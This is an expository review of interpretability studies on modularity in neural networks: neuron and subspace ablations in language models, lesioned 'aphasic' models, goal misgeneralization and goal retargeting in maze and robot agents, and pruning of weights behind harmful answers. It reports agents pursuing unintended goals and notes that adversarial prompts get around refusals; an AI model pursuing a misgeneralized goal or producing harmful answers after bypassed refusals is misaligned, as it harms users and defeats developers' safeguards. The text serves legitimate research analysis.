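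In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for separate skills in six open models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about people. They chose these domains because each depends on a different network of regions in the human brain.

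Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". An arithmetic pair might be 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. The researchers kept only the pairs in which a model answered both problems correctly.

They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to choosing the right answer. The parts of the models they examined contain between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons, too many to test one by one, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

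$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

The two $z$ values are neuron $i$'s activations on the two versions of a problem. The gradient $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ measures how much a small change in that activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it responds differently to "keys" and "key" and influences the choice of verb. For each task, Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all the problems and selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model.

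Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of the neurons selected for either one, while two tasks from different domains shared 3.0 per cent. Two random sets of this size would share only about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks from different domains share far more of their important neurons than chance would predict.

The researchers next ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model performed a different task. Ablating them during the same task would have lowered performance almost automatically, because the neurons were selected for their estimated effect on it. Using a different task also helps distinguish a general skill from quirks of one set of questions. Neurons that matter for addition should also matter for multiplication if they support arithmetic in general, but not if they only respond to plus signs.

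Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Formal reasoning dominates the first average, since it supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. The results for each domain were:

| Neurons ablated | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
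| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Ablating neurons for the three kinds of reasoning lowered scores on language tasks by only 0.4 points, so language and reasoning form a clear crossover double dissociation. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. All six models showed the same overall pattern.

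Han and colleagues compared ablations between domains but did not run matched random ablations. Their comparison is a stricter control in one respect, because it removes the same number of neurons but chooses ones known to matter for something.

### Replacing activations with zeros, averages or misleading values

The main experiment used counterfactual ablation, which replaces each selected neuron's activation with the one it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. For example, the model would receive 132 − 129 as input while the selected neurons had their activations from 130 − 129. This keeps every activation within its normal range, which replacing activations with zeros or averages may not do, but it also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer.

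Counterfactual ablation also disrupts less than removal does, because a neuron with the same activation on both versions keeps its value, even if the model could not do the task without it. For instance, swapping one subtraction problem for another will hardly affect a neuron that helps the model recognise subtraction problems in general. The method could therefore miss components that several domains share.

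Han and colleagues compared three methods in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell below gives the drop on other tasks in the same domain, then the drop on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons ablated | Counterfactual | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
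| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The ablations remain selective with all three methods, so the dissociation does not depend on misleading the model. But performance drops much less when activations are replaced with averages or zeros. Using averages for the physical-reasoning neurons lowered the model's score on other physical tasks by less than two points. These neurons may supply only a small part of the skill, or backup components may have compensated for their loss.

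The separation also weakens as the ablations grow. In the same model, counterfactual ablation of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons lowered scores by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points in other domains. Ablating the top 5 per cent lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The skills seem to overlap least in the neurons that influence them most.

In one example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they zeroed the top 5 per cent of language neurons, a large ablation, the model described the physics correctly but made grammatical errors. After they zeroed the top 5 per cent of physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

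### Dissociations that no single neuron shows

Experiments that ablate individual neurons can miss skills that occupy separate subspaces. Saha and colleagues therefore defined three levels of modularity. They took a layer's activations $h$ and looked for a matrix $Q$ that divides them into a part for function A, a part for function B and a remainder:

$$Qh = [z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}]$$

The levels differ in what $Q$ may do:

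- **Unit-level modularity:** $Q$ only reorders the neurons, so A and B must depend on different neurons.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** $Q$ may rotate the activations, so A and B can depend on perpendicular subspaces that each involve every neuron.
- **Linear modularity:** $Q$ may also stretch and skew the activations, up to a limit, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular.

Each definition includes the previous one as a special case.

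A two-neuron network illustrates why rotation matters. Suppose $m$ represents motion (positive for right, negative for left) and $c$ represents colour (positive for red, negative for green). One neuron's activation is $m + c$ and the other's is $m - c$. The network can recover the motion by averaging the two activations, and the colour by taking half their difference.

If $m = 2$ and $c = 6$, the activations are 8 and −4. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the recovered motion from 2 to −2, so the network outputs the wrong direction. If instead $m = 6$ and $c = 2$, the same ablation changes the recovered colour from 2 to −2. Removing either neuron harms both tasks, so a researcher who tested only neurons would conclude that motion and colour were inseparable. But subtracting the average of the two activations from each turns 8 and −4 into 6 and −6, which removes the motion and leaves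 the colour at 6.

Saha and colleagues score the separation with a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\left(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\right)$$

Here $\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}$ is the intended drop in accuracy on task A after ablating A's own part, and $\Delta_A^{\text{col}}$ is the collateral drop on task A after ablating B's part. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two collateral drops, so it will be low if either ablation is not selective, even if the other works well.

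They trained ten small recurrent networks, each with 256 units, to report either motion or colour when both were present. After finding subspaces with a general linear map, they obtained these average scores:

| Ablation | Motion correct | Colour correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger collateral drop is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. The index could hardly exceed 0.37, because each question had two possible answers and a network that had lost a skill entirely would still score 50 per cent by guessing. Neither reordering the neurons nor rotating the activations produced much of a dissociation in these networks, so the directions that carry motion and colour are probably not perpendicular.

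A positive index always implies a crossover, because each ablation then harms the other task less than that task's own ablation does. But the two tasks may still use the same components. If one task relies 80 per cent on one component and 20 per cent on a second, and the other task does the reverse, the index would be 0.6.

### Softplus and tanh networks

Saha and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks at once and compared two tasks with little in common: pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used a softplus function, which never gives a negative output, and others used tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1.

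| How the parts are defined | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of the neurons varied mainly with one of the two tasks, so ablating neurons already separated the tasks well. In the tanh networks, only 30 per cent did, and ablating them harmed the other task as much as the targeted one. The subspaces show that the tanh networks can also separate the two tasks, though less cleanly than the softplus networks. An earlier study had concluded from similar neuron ablation results that tanh networks lack modules.

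### Why a search over rotations needs new data

A rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and a general linear map has 65,536. With so many, a search might find directions that separate two tasks only because of chance patterns in the trials it used. Researchers run the same risk when they try many ablations and keep the best. To guard against this, Saha and colleagues ran their ablations on 500 new trials of each task.

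The researchers also checked whether the flexibility of the linear maps could by itself produce a dissociation. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts averaged 0.001, and maps fitted after shuffling the correct answers averaged 0.01. When the researchers tried to separate two tasks that both required comparing the strength of stimuli, the best linear map scored no more than about 0.05. These controls make it very unlikely that the search itself produced the dissociations.

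Another check illustrates why probing alone is not enough. In each motion and colour network, the researchers found the single direction that best predicted the motion. That direction accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in motion, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Both tasks also need information from outside the subspaces. Ablating the remainder lowered accuracy on both motion and colour to about 72 per cent. The remainder seems to hold information that the tasks share or that duplicates what the subspaces carry.

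The evidence from larger networks is more limited. Saha and colleagues found subspaces for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They tested these by checking whether an image's or a sentence's nearest neighbours in a subspace shared the intended property. In GPT-2 XL, reordering the neurons did not separate syntax from meaning at all, but linear subspaces separated them well. The researchers did not ablate the subspaces and measure the models' behaviour, although the paper's abstract describes these functions as dissociating under ablation. The result therefore shows that the information is separable, but not yet that the skills are.

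### Neurons or subspaces?

Single neurons may be more informative than many researchers had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons in language models with the features that sparse autoencoders produce. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that describes activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper found that the neurons gave an equally sparse description.

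This finding is compatible with those of Saha and colleagues, partly because the two studies examined different parts of the models. Arora and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, examined neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each of these neurons applies its own non-linear function, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons during training. Saha and colleagues used the output of a whole layer near the end of each language model, averaged over the words of a sentence, where this tendency may be weaker.

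A neuron with one clear function may contribute to several skills. One that detects plural nouns, for example, could contribute to grammar, counting and judging whether a shelf will hold several books. Conversely, a skill might depend on thousands of neurons that each have a simple function. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that neurons with similar functions tended to fall into the same groups, called experts. Disturbing 3 per cent of the experts brought performance on the corresponding function close to guessing, and did more harm than disturbing the same number of individual specialised neurons.

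It makes sense to try ablating neurons first, because a search over sets of neurons has less freedom to fit chance patterns than a search over subspaces, and a positive result is easier to check. If ablating neurons does not dissociate two functions, researchers should try subspaces before concluding that the functions are inseparable.

### Artificial aphasia

Other researchers have tried to give language models aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with poor grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

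Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, trained models on patients' speech and ranked the components by their contribution to that training. They measured each component's contribution by multiplying its weights by their gradients and summing the absolute values of the products. Ablating up to 2 per cent of the components, starting with the highest-ranked, lowered scores on a clinical language test more than ablating the same number at random. In an ordinary model, the ablations for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia eventually lowered the score by similar amounts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its groups of neurons for each token, the Wernicke ablation lowered the score faster than the Broca ablation. This difference is not a double dissociation, because the test gave a single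 overall score and the difference could reflect severity.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights in five models with about a billion parameters each and compared the models' writing with transcripts of patients' speech. The models produced all the symptoms on the researchers' list, but in different combinations. In texts that specialists had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in the models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 from models. Damaged models were also much more likely to get stuck repeating themselves, though the researchers always chose the most likely next token, which may have encouraged this.

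*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows especially clearly the need for new test material. It searched for sets of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, whose removal would make a model tell a story in the style of one type of aphasia. The search often succeeded, but the sets for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia typically shared about half of their heads. When the damaged models answered other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type, although the damage still harmed their language in general. The search had found heads whose removal produced a particular answer, not a part of the model responsible for grammar or meaning.

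Steering transferred better to new prompts. When the researchers added a direction for Broca's aphasia, at least one of two experts labeled 44 of 76 answers Broca-like, compared with 13 of 77 with the Wernicke direction. At least one expert labeled 44 of 77 answers Wernicke-like with the Wernicke direction, compared with 9 of 76 with the Broca direction.

### How far the older objections still apply

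Han and colleagues' design overcomes many of the objections based on simulations with small networks. The pattern recurs in six models, each with more than a million neurons, so chance effects of a few influential units are unlikely to explain it. The researchers reported averages over all 2,070 combinations of source and target tasks, rather than picking out a few striking cases as Juola and Plunkett's imaginary neurologist did. When they shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times, the arbitrary groups almost never differed as much as the real ones.

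Ablating the language neurons harmed language more than reasoning. This does not fit the explanation that whatever a network learned last fails first, because if language were more robust than reasoning, reasoning should have suffered more. The crossover also rules out a single resource whose loss lowers every score. Both halves of the dissociation used the same method and the same number of neurons.

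Two tasks might still depend unequally on shared components, as concrete and abstract words did in Plaut and Shallice's reading network. The neurons selected for different skills overlap, and larger ablations also impair skills they were not meant to target, which suggests that this is at least partly true. The skills are probably better described as relying on largely different critical neurons within a shared network.

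It is also unclear what each set of neurons does. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same kind of prompt, with two solved examples before the question, and the researchers measured each neuron's contribution just before the answer. Some of the physical-reasoning neurons might therefore help the model follow this format. Han and colleagues showed that similarity in the prompts' wording reproduced the four domains much less well than the neurons did, but format could still have an effect. Format is a less plausible explanation for the formal-reasoning neurons, because the answers in those tasks included numbers, words and logical formulas. Presenting the physical problems in several formats would help test this explanation.

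Even a perfect separation between skills would not show that a model's goal was separate from them. Han and colleagues' experiments varied the skill the models needed but not what they were pursuing, since their job was always to give the correct answer. In one social task, the models had to work out what someone who goes to the gym every day wants, but working out another person's goal is itself a skill.

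An agent that always heads for coins might have separate modules for vision, memory and planning. Its vision might pick out coins more readily than gems, its memory might keep coin locations and discard gem locations, and its planner might favour routes that pass coins. Each skill could fail while the others still worked, but redirecting the agent to gems would require changing all three modules.

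## Agents in mazes and grids: finding and moving a goal

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

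This agent seems to have had the skill its designers wanted but an unintended goal. An agent could plausibly have the same skill and the intended goal, and Langosco and colleagues came close to producing such an agent. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin.

But those agents were different networks, and their weights may have differed throughout. The comparison suggests that networks with similar skills can have different goals, but it doesn't show that any one network keeps its goal and its skills in separate parts. The original experiment cannot show that either, because the researchers moved the coin but did not change the network. A network that stored the objective "reach the right-hand end" and planned a route there would run past the coin. A network made up of habits such as running right and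 jumping at gaps, in which the goal and the skill are the same thing, would also run past it.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition has the same limitation. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the environment: that an agent was pursuing some reward, or that a "device" was following a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

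In a small grid world, one simulated agent walked to where its target had been during training. Its path was about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The device explanation was more probable for another agent, which got stuck when its starting position changed. Both calculations use only the path, so they would give the same result for any two networks that moved the same way.

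Further behavioural tests can at least narrow down what the goal is. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to reach the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it was just moving right.

The system also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward. Training uses these estimates to adjust the component that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and they didn't discernibly change when a coin was present. Someone looking for the agent's goal in the critic might have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. A component can therefore seem to represent what an agent values without controlling where the agent goes.

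### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the inside of one of these networks, which had 3.5 million parameters, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During its training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

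Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a point they called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the corner or to the decision square, and three such distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy. They concluded that the network pursued several goals and that the maze's layout affected which one prevailed.

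About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers displayed these grids as pictures, moved the cheese around, and found 11 channels whose activations were high wherever the cheese was.

They then used activation patching to test whether these channels affected the agent's choices, replacing the activations in all 11 channels with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the replacement should have had no effect when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differed. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 per cent when it was somewhere else.

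As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to 11 other channels chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in the probabilities of the agent's moves over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect of replacing channels only for the cheese-tracking ones, so they seem to carry its position. But replacing them still had 70 per cent as much effect when the cheese had not moved, which suggests that they also carry other information. The average effects are small, perhaps because few squares in a maze offer a real choice of direction.

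### How far the agent could be redirected

Mini and colleagues next tried to choose the agent's destination. They picked a position in the maze and set the corresponding activation in channel 55 to a high value, changing only one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Like real cheese, the edit did not always attract the agent.

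To measure the effect, they took the shortest path from the start to each target square and calculated

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps in the path, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the correct move at step $i$. $P$ is a kind of average of these probabilities. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, $P$ averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

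An agent with a 0.695 chance of making the right move at each of ten steps will walk straight to the target only about 3 per cent of the time. It could still get there after a wrong turn, so the real success rate may be higher. The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of locating cheese that the researchers did not find.

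Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". They are redundant because several channels encode the same position, distributed because no single channel accounts for the whole effect, and retargetable because changing them can send the agent somewhere else without further training.

Researchers can send the agent to a new destination using the same maze-solving machinery, as one would expect if the network had a goal slot. Having 11 copies of the goal would still be compatible with a slot if researchers could rewrite all of them together. But the agent may still head to the top right corner after researchers have edited all 11 channels, which is harder to reconcile with a single slot. At best, these channels hold one of the agent's possible destinations, and something else helps determine whether the agent goes there.

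### A new goal or misplaced cheese?

The edits may not have changed the agent's goal. The 11 channels track the cheese, so a high activation in one of them may make the network represent cheese where there is none. The agent would then go to the wrong place while still pursuing cheese.

Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments supports this interpretation. They recorded the network's activations $h$ at the start of a maze, with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector:

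$$v = h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}}$$

Subtracting $v$ as the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to head for the cheese. The network may have stopped detecting the cheese rather than lost the goal of reaching it. At the starting square, $h_{\text{cheese}} - v$ is exactly $h_{\text{no cheese}}$, so the later layers receive what they would have received if the maze had contained no cheese. Elsewhere the match is only approximate. The researchers concluded that subtracting $v$ probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at a particular location, although in a few mazes the agent behaved differently than it did when the cheese was really absent.

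Two other results fit this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, whereas a vector that weakened the pursuit of cheese should work wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector also did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, which makes sense if the vector signals that cheese is present, because the network had already detected it.

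The researchers made a similar vector for the top right corner by comparing a maze with a version in which a path reached that corner. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, and it often worked in other mazes. They suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner. But since the two versions had different walls, the vector might instead make the network represent an open path.

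Moving the objects would help distinguish a change of goal from a change in perception. If an edit had made the agent pursue gems instead of cheese, it should work wherever the gems were. But Mini and colleagues had to choose a new position in the channel for each destination.

Even if the edits had changed the goal, they would have provided only half of a double dissociation, because the researchers did not also try to impair the agent's navigation while leaving its destination the same. The measure $P$ would also make the two effects hard to distinguish, because it falls both when the agent heads somewhere else and when it heads for the target clumsily.

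### Patching one layer or all of them

Researchers can tell a language model its goal in words, which should make it easier to vary the goal while keeping everything else the same. Arghal and colleagues used activation patching on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through text grids toward a square marked G. But they varied the positions of things in the grid and kept the instruction the same.

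They used pairs of seven-by-seven grids in which either the agent or the goal square had moved. In each pair, no move was correct in both grids, and the unpatched model chose correctly in both. They then patched the model by running it on one grid with some of its activations replaced by those from the other. When they patched any one of three layers alone, the model's chosen move did not change in any of 456 runs. When they patched all the layers at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer, the move always changed. They also tested pairs of grids in which the same move was correct, and the model's choice stayed the same in all 144 runs, so the patches did not simply disrupt the model.

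The success of patching every layer does not show where the goal is. Patching every layer at the tokens describing the grid replaces everything the model has computed there, which is much like giving it the other grid as input. Doing so at the token before the answer copies the activity from which the model produces its answer. Both patches should work whether the model has a compact goal slot or a goal spread over every layer, and they would work even on a network that had only memorised a move for each grid.

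The failures with single layers do not rule out a compact representation either. Arghal and colleagues tested only three layers, and patching one layer at a time can miss information that several layers duplicate. They reasonably conclude that the information that determines the move is probably distributed across layers. Patching progressively smaller groups of layers could show how widely it is distributed.

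None of these patches could have shown that the model had a new goal, because its task in both grids was to reach G. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a single grid with two targets and patching between runs that instruct the model to reach different targets. The positions would then be identical in both runs, so a change of destination could not come from copying a different map.

Arghal and colleagues also investigated whether the model's mistakes came from pursuing a different goal or from representing the grid inaccurately. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that their probes reconstructed from the model's activations. This suggests that the model was often heading for G using an inaccurate map. The evidence is not strong, though, because two of the four possible moves are often correct in an open grid, so many wrong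 moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves matched the real grid slightly more often (about 87 per cent) than the reconstructed one (82.5 per cent).

Some mistakes may have had another cause. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were toward the key. Such moves made up only about 3 per cent of the total. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a researcher who found and edited the representation of the instructed goal might leave the attraction to keys in place, like the maze network's tendency to head for the top right corner.

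### Robots that reach for the old position

In the robot experiment from *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, copying 20 activation dimensions from one task into another left the robot's movements intact but did not control its goal. The robot still completed its original task every time in three of the five task pairs, and 67 per cent of the time in a fourth. Copying all 1,024 dimensions made it fail in four of the five pairs.

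The researchers also copied 15 dimensions associated with movement, and the robot again completed its own task. If replacing the movement dimensions does not disturb movement, the robot's ability to move after its goal dimensions are changed is not good evidence that goal and movement are separate.

A larger patch changed which task a robot performed. The researchers used $\pi_{0.5}$, a system in which a vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and an "action expert" generates the movements. They recorded activations from the last two layers of the action expert during one task, then replayed them in a real robot arm that had been told to do another. The arm switched to the recorded task in all 26 runs, and in 18 of 26 with the two tasks reversed. Random activations of the same size produced the recorded task in one of 48 runs.

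The patch transferred a path through space, not the goal of picking up the object. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording, the patched arm went to the old position in all 50 runs. It closed on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. Without the patch, the arm went to the object's new position. The patched arm's failure is unsurprising, because the researchers overwrote the layers just before the output at every step, so the camera's input could have little effect on the arm's movement.

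In simulations with a smaller system called SmolVLA, patching the action expert tended to make the robot reach for the wrong place, while patching the vision-language model tended to make it stall. The paper concludes that the vision-language model selects the goal and the action expert generates the movements. That would fit a double dissociation, but the robot did not complete its instructed task in any of the 720 runs. A stalled robot may have lost its goal, or it may still have the goal but be unable to act on it.

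The most promising result comes from an experiment on the vision-language model in $\pi_{0.5}$. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in scenes where the robot could do several different tasks. They then added a direction to the activations in one early layer. They had obtained this direction by averaging the difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler. The robot completed the chosen task this often:

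| Instruction | Direction added | Successes in 150 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 139 |
| Filler | None | 12 |
| Filler | For the chosen task | 113 |
| Filler | Random, same size | 6 |
| Filler | For a different task | 2 |

Similar edits, some of them more complicated, worked in four of the five kinds of robot system tested. The researchers calculated each direction by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same, so the edits probably did not work by changing where the robot perceived objects to be. This makes the result better evidence about goals than the result from editing the maze network.

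This experiment does not yet show that the goal can be replaced. The researchers supplied a goal when the robot had no meaningful instruction, and did not test whether the edit could override a competing one. They also calculated each direction in the same scene where they used it, so a direction that seems to encode the goal of picking up an object may be tied to a place, as the experiment with the robot arm showed. Moving the objects after calculating the direction would test this.

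### Goals that cannot be read from the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard would doubt that these researchers were looking for the right thing. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal mechanisms, and that even one system may have several ways of pursuing it. So there may be no internal feature that all systems with a particular goal share. They tried to illustrate this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, in which neither linear nor non-linear classifiers could identify a network's task from its raw weights.

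A simpler example shows why this failure does not count for much against interventions. Suppose that a network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $u$ and then by a weight $v$:

$$\text{output} = uvx$$

On one task, the output should have the same sign as the input, and on the other, the opposite sign. Weights of 2 and 3 or −2 and −3 would solve the first task, and weights of 2 and −3 or −2 and 3 would solve the second. Neither weight alone is enough to identify the task, and no linear classifier could separate all the solutions to one task from all the solutions to the other. Yet reversing the sign of $v$ always makes the network do the other task equally well.

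A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply the two weights in this example. The problem is harder in larger networks, partly because two networks can do the same thing with their hidden units in a different order. Researchers who intervene on a network do not need a code that works for every network. They can compare one network's activity under different conditions, as Mini and colleagues did to find the 11 cheese-tracking channels. Another network trained the same way might use different channels, but the edits would still work in this one. Rajcic and Søgaard did not try to change what any of their networks did.

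Their argument suggests that researchers will have to repeat the search in each new network. It is also a reason to expect that removing one mechanism will often leave others that serve the same goal, as seems to happen in the maze network.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a goal can be described in many ways. In their example, a mouse looking for cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or just something to eat. Langosco and colleagues found a real case of this ambiguity. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" described its behaviour equally well during training. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

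An intervention does not remove this ambiguity. If an edit makes an agent switch from coins to green gems, it may now be pursuing gems or anything green. Further tests can rule out some descriptions of the new goal, but probably never all the alternatives. Researchers can still show that a goal has changed without describing it completely. It would be enough if the agent reliably chose coins over gems before the edit and gems over coins afterwards, wherever the objects were.

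## Harmful answers: a removable mechanism or shared machinery

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with malware. Adversarial prompts often get around these refusals, so the models must still be able to give harmful answers. Giving one takes both a tendency to comply and the skill to answer, which makes it a useful test of whether researchers can remove a tendency from a large model without damaging its skills. Two studies came to opposite conclusions. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set a tiny share of the weights to zero. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers and kept most of their other abilities. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that directions with a strong effect on safety also affected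 usefulness.

### About one weight in 100,000

Orgad and colleagues mainly used three open models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They collected harmful answers from versions of these models that no longer refused, and calculated a score for each weight $W$:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model assigns the harmful answer a higher probability. If a weight is 0.5 and the derivative of the loss with respect to it is −0.2, the weight's score is their product, −0.1. Setting that weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1, making the harmful answer less likely.

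The researchers averaged each weight's score over 412 answers and selected the weights with the most negative averages. They left out any that were also important for a set of harmless instructions. The remaining weights were 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

An automatic classifier then rated the models' answers from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers that were both willing and specific. With refusals bypassed, pruning these weights lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.55 to 0.04 and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 0.17 to 0.00. The effect was smaller in a harder test that used new requests and also removed the models' refusals. In that test, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the 32-billion-parameter model still scored 0.46 after pruning.

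Pruning weights chosen using one type of harmful answer also reduced other types. For example, pruning the weights that supported answers about malware made the models worse at producing hate speech. The researchers had excluded requests that belonged to both categories, so the weights seem to support something that different kinds of harmful answer share.

Pruning reduced general abilities modestly. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68 to 64 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 69 to 65 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on a set of language benchmarks fell by four or five points, with the largest losses in following instructions. These benchmarks are better evidence than trivia accuracy, which was bound not to fall far because the researchers had used it to decide how many weights to prune.

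### What the controls rule out

As a control, Orgad and colleagues removed random weights, matching the targeted ablation in the number and approximate size of the weights removed from each part of the model. This changed neither the harmfulness scores nor the benchmark scores. The number of weights removed therefore does not explain the effect, but the control is weak because a large model can lose almost any 80,000 weights without noticeable effect. In a case study by Wang and colleagues, models with random lesions to 2 per cent of their components still gave largely coherent answers to "How are you today?".

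A more demanding control pruned the weights ranked just below the selected ones. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less, and it damaged instruction following more in the 8-billion-parameter model. The ranking therefore identifies weights that matter particularly for harmful answers, although no sharp boundary separates them from the rest.

The researchers also tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way. As accuracy on trivia questions fell, the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. The method failed to separate these two abilities, so it is unlikely to be able to separate every pair.

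Separation also depended on the model's training. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than ten points.

| Stage of training | Refusals bypassed | Refusals also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 47.1% | Not tested |
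| Training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
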